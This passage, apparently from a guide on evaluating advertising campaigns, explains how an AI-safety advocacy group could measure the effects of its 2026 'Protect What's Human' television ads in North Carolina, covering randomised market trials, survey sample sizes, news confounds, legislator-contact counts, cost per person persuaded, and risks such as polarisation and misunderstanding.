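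Suppose the institute had formed five pairs of similar states and tossed a coin to decide which state in each pair got the advertisements, and support then rose more in the advertised state in all five pairs. If the advertisements had no effect, the advertised state would have an even chance of gaining more in each pair, so the chance of it gaining more in all five would be 1 in 32. The chance of it gaining more in either all five or none would be 1 in 16, or about 6 percent. So even the best possible result would narrowly miss the usual 5 percent standard for statistical significance. The real campaign provides weaker evidence, because the institute did not assign the advertisements at random.

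### Random assignment in the field

The strongest design is to choose at random where or to whom to show the advertisements, as the CDC did when it selected 67 television markets for extra Tips advertising. The two groups can still differ by chance, but an evaluator can calculate how large these differences are likely to be.

It is too late to randomise the first five states, but the institute could still randomise where it advertises next. It could choose 60 media markets it has not yet reached and arrange them in 30 pairs, each within one state so that both markets have the same bills and governor. A coin toss would decide which market in each pair received the advertisements first. The other could receive them six months later, so no market would be permanently excluded. During those six months, the institute would also have to restrict its streaming and online advertisements to the markets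 chosen to go first.

An independent firm could interview 100 people in each market before the campaign and again just before the second wave of advertising. If opinion in a typical market would otherwise drift about two points from the average, interviewing those 6,000 people could reliably detect an effect of about three points. The Tips campaign spent 9 percent of its budget on evaluation. The same share of $8 million would be $720,000, or $60 for each of the 12,000 interviews. The institute should publish its main question and method of analysis before the coin tosses.

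Some television services can also send different advertisements to different households watching the same programme. Randomising households gives the evaluator thousands of units instead of 60. The comparison has to include every household in each group, even those that never turned on the television, because comparing only the households that watched would have the same problem as relying on recall. If support is 0.4 points higher in the whole advertised group and 40 percent of its households saw an advertisement, the effect among those who saw it was about one point (0.4 points divided by 0.40).

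Effects that small are very hard to detect with surveys, because finding a difference of 0.4 points would take about 245,000 people in each group. Randomising households also misses effects that work through the community, such as a newspaper story or a senator noticing that her district is talking about AI. An institute that mainly wants to influence legislators would therefore learn more by randomising whole regions.

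### The news of 2026

A study that interviewed North Carolinians in January and again in October would have picked up the effects of one of the busiest periods of AI news so far. In the month of the launch, Anthropic refused to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of its AI and lost its government work. The institute's later newsletters lead with Anthropic's Mythos model and the Pope's first encyclical, which was about AI. The Hugging Face break-in, Jacob Coxon's resignation, the Team Human videos and the White House accord followed. October headlines in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter* refer to fears of a "Hackpocalypse".

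A campaign effect of two or three points over several months would be too small to detect next to the jump in salience that David Shor reported for a single week of that autumn. Concern also rose where the institute bought no advertising. YouGov published *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* in September, after a week of warnings in the news.

Answers to some questions hardly changed. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 53 percent of adults thought AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed from March. A before-and-after study in the same country that summer could therefore have made a campaign look like a success or a failure, depending on which question it used.

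Comparison states remove the effect of the news only if the news affected opinion equally in both groups of states. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of liberals concerned about AI ending humanity rose from 42 percent in 2023 to 61 percent in 2026, while the share of conservatives went from 45 to 44 percent. If a frightening event raises concern by 12 points among Democrats and by 2 among Republicans, it raises overall concern by 8 points in a state that is 60 percent Democratic and by 6 points in one that is 40 percent Democratic. That two-point difference would account for most of the three-point effect in the example.

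News can also make a campaign more effective. Someone who saw "Hands" in March might have taken the July break-in more seriously as a result. The difference between states that saw the advertisements and comparison states would rightly include that effect, but the same advertisements might achieve less in a year with less such news.

National surveys by other organisations can help track the background trend. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI W38 Topline* (2026) gives answers to the same questions from 1,330 people in February and March and 1,320 in June and July. Only about 40 people in each survey would be North Carolinians, too few to show how that state differed from the rest.

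### Salience and contacts with legislators

An evaluator can measure the salience of AI by asking people, before any question mentions it, to name the most important problem facing their state. Few will name AI, but a rise from 2 to 4 percent would mean more than a similar rise in agreement with a popular principle.

Asking people whether they have contacted a legislator is less reliable, because many like to think of themselves as active citizens. Campaign groups can often count contacts directly. Future of Life Institute's *Contact your Legislators* is a web form that finds people's representatives and sends the message for them, so the institute could count messages by place and week. But the form sends messages to members of Congress, and the North Carolina advertisements were meant to influence state lawmakers. Center for AI Safety's *Reach Your Officials About AI* uses a home address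 to find state representatives and can send messages to them too, so a form like it would suit an evaluation in one state better.

National totals don't show how much a campaign added. ControlAI's *Mail your Congress Members*, which sends printed letters, invites visitors to join more than 15,000 people who have already contacted their representatives. Some of them would have written without the campaign, and some may have written because of the break-in. If the 30 markets with advertising produced 900 letters and the 30 without it produced 600, the campaign added about 300, give or take chance differences between markets. The group should count people rather than messages, since one person can send several.

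A form misses people who telephone or write on their own. Legislators' offices could fill that gap if some agreed to share weekly counts of messages about AI. The evaluator could also end the survey by offering to send the respondent's representative a short message. Few would accept, but each acceptance would be an action that the evaluator could count and compare between advertised and comparison markets.

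Petition signatures are easy to count, but it is often hard to measure a campaign's effect from them. Ekō's *Stop the Race to Replace Humans* (2026) collects signatures for the Pro-Human AI Declaration, a statement of principles that the institute helped to organise. Signatories give their name, email address and country. If they had also given a postcode, the organisers could have checked whether more people signed in areas where "Protect What's Human" was on television.

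### Who gets the credit for a law?

In 2025 opponents of a proposed ban on state AI laws gathered more than 60,000 signatures, according to Common Sense Media's *More than 60,000 Americans Urge the U.S. Senate*. Accountable Tech and Public Citizen also spoke out against the ban, and the Senate then removed it. These groups, Steve Bannon and Senator Marsha Blackburn may all have helped, but the ban might still have failed if any one of them had not opposed it. Because there was only one vote, no survey can determine whose opposition made the difference.

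A law can also pass where a campaign never advertised. In a 2026 newsletter, the institute announced that Illinois, which was not among the campaign's first five states, had passed America's strongest AI safety bill. If the same bill had passed in Michigan, the institute could have credited the advertisements, and few people would have questioned the claim.

An evaluator can at least look for the steps between an advertisement and a vote. She could record each legislator's public position before the campaign, then ask staff afterwards, in confidence, what, if anything, changed it and whether they had heard from constituents. If an undecided senator promised her vote before the first advertisement aired, the campaign cannot have won it. The evaluator could also ask opponents' staff, who have no reason to flatter the campaign.

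*How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach* compares the rate at which ControlAI recruited British parliamentarians with the rates for eight earlier campaigns, including Friends of the Earth's Big Ask on climate change, taking account of each campaign's staff and initial advantages. This is a sensible way to judge whether a small team recruited quickly, but it cannot show how many of those parliamentarians would vote differently. The conclusion that ControlAI's work is among the most cost-effective available depends on how much their support turns out to be worth.

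### The cost of changing one person's mind

Donors want to know what a campaign achieved for its money. A simple measure is:

cost per person moved = spending / (adults × share reached × effect among those reached)

North Carolina has roughly 8 million adults. Suppose the $1.2 million campaign reached 40 percent of them, or 3.2 million people, and raised support for regulation among that group by one percentage point. It would then have persuaded 32,000 people, at a cost of $37.50 each. Only the spending figure comes from a report about the campaign. The other figures are assumptions, and the cost per person is very sensitive to them.

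| Share reached | Effect among those reached | People moved | Cost per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 points | 96,000 | $12.50 |
| 40% | 1 point | 32,000 | $37.50 |
| 20% | 1 point | 16,000 | $75 |
| 40% | 0.1 points | 3,200 | $375 |

If half of the people persuaded by the campaign have returned to their old opinion by the time the legislature votes, every cost in the table doubles. The $1.2 million may also exclude the cost of staff and of making the advertisements.

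The uncertainty in the measured effect matters even more. Suppose a good trial estimated the effect at one percentage point, with a margin of error from zero to two. The cost per person moved would then be at least $18.75, with no upper limit, because if the true effect were zero, no amount of spending would move anyone. A group that reports $37.50 should also report that range.

A one-point change among 40 percent of adults is only 0.4 points across the state, too small for an ordinary survey to detect. The effect could be much larger. The campaign spent about 15 cents per adult in North Carolina, and the first Tips campaign spent about 20 cents per American adult, though advertising cost less in 2012. A three-point rise among all North Carolinians, similar to the rise in conversations about smoking during the Tips campaign, would lower the cost to $5 for each person whose opinion changed,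 but nobody has shown that opinion about AI responds in the same way.

The value of changing one person's mind also depends on the campaign. The calculation counts someone who has shifted from "unsure" to "somewhat support" the same as someone who will now call her senator every month. A group whose plan depends on letters should instead use the cost per additional letter, which was $400 if the North Carolina campaign produced 3,000 additional letters to state lawmakers.

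### Tests for unwanted effects

A campaign can do harm even if it raises average support. The evaluator can check for harm by asking a few extra questions, in the same way, in places where the ads ran and in comparison places.

**Polarisation.** A campaign might raise support by eight points among Democrats and lower it by two among Republicans. If the two parties are equally large, the average effect is three points, as in the earlier example, but the campaign has widened the gap between the parties by ten points. The evaluator should therefore report the effect for each party. This is expensive, because detecting a difference between two parties' effects takes about four times as many interviews as detecting an overall effect of the same size.

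Democrats and Republicans have been drifting apart on AI across the country, so a widening gap between them doesn't by itself show that a campaign caused it. Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports that about three quarters of Democrats and half of Republicans think AI is developing too fast. In YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), 53 percent of Democrats and 29 percent of Republicans call AI's risks very serious. The evaluator has to check whether the parties drifted further apart where the advertisements ran than elsewhere.

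Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, told the pollsters' reporter that he could picture self-driving trucks on the motorway day and night, and added, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it." A survey that measured only worry would miss this fatalism, so the evaluator should also ask whether people like the respondent can influence how AI develops, and whether a law could make it safer. A worried viewer may have no idea how to act on a demand such as "Regulate AI".

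**Distrust.** Three quarters of Americans have little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, according to the Quinnipiac University Poll. A campaign may deliberately lower this trust further, but it may also reduce trust in scientists who work on AI, or in the campaigners. *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public* accuses organisations of surveying the public to find whatever messages will turn people against AI. Viewers who saw this accusation might reconsider an advertisement they had liked.

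To find out how much its reputation matters, the institute could tell a random half of respondents in the second survey that the sponsor of "Hands" also organised a petition to prohibit superintelligence, and then ask all respondents whether they trust the sponsor. Much lower trust among the informed half would mean that the campaign's support depends on people not knowing who is behind it.

**Misunderstanding.** In another recent campaign, a Las Vegas receptionist service called Abby Connect put up posters in San Francisco for an invented app that would let parents hand over parenting to AI. Its chief executive told the Las Vegas Review-Journal (*This Las Vegas company launched an anti-AI campaign in San Francisco*) that people thought the app was real, although the app's website called anyone who wanted it a bad parent. Some may now believe that such an app is on sale.

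"Protect What's Human" leaves viewers to guess much of what its sponsor wants. The institute's chief executive, Anthony Aguirre, told Cardinal & Pine that he wants independent safety tests before companies release AI systems. A viewer who has only seen children on bicycles and hands on wheat might think the sponsor wants to ban chatbots, protect farmers or stop schools from using computers. Interviewers should ask people who remember the advertisements what the sponsor wants the government to do, and record their full answers. If most of them don't mention safety tests, any support the campaign has gained is for whatever policies they imagined.
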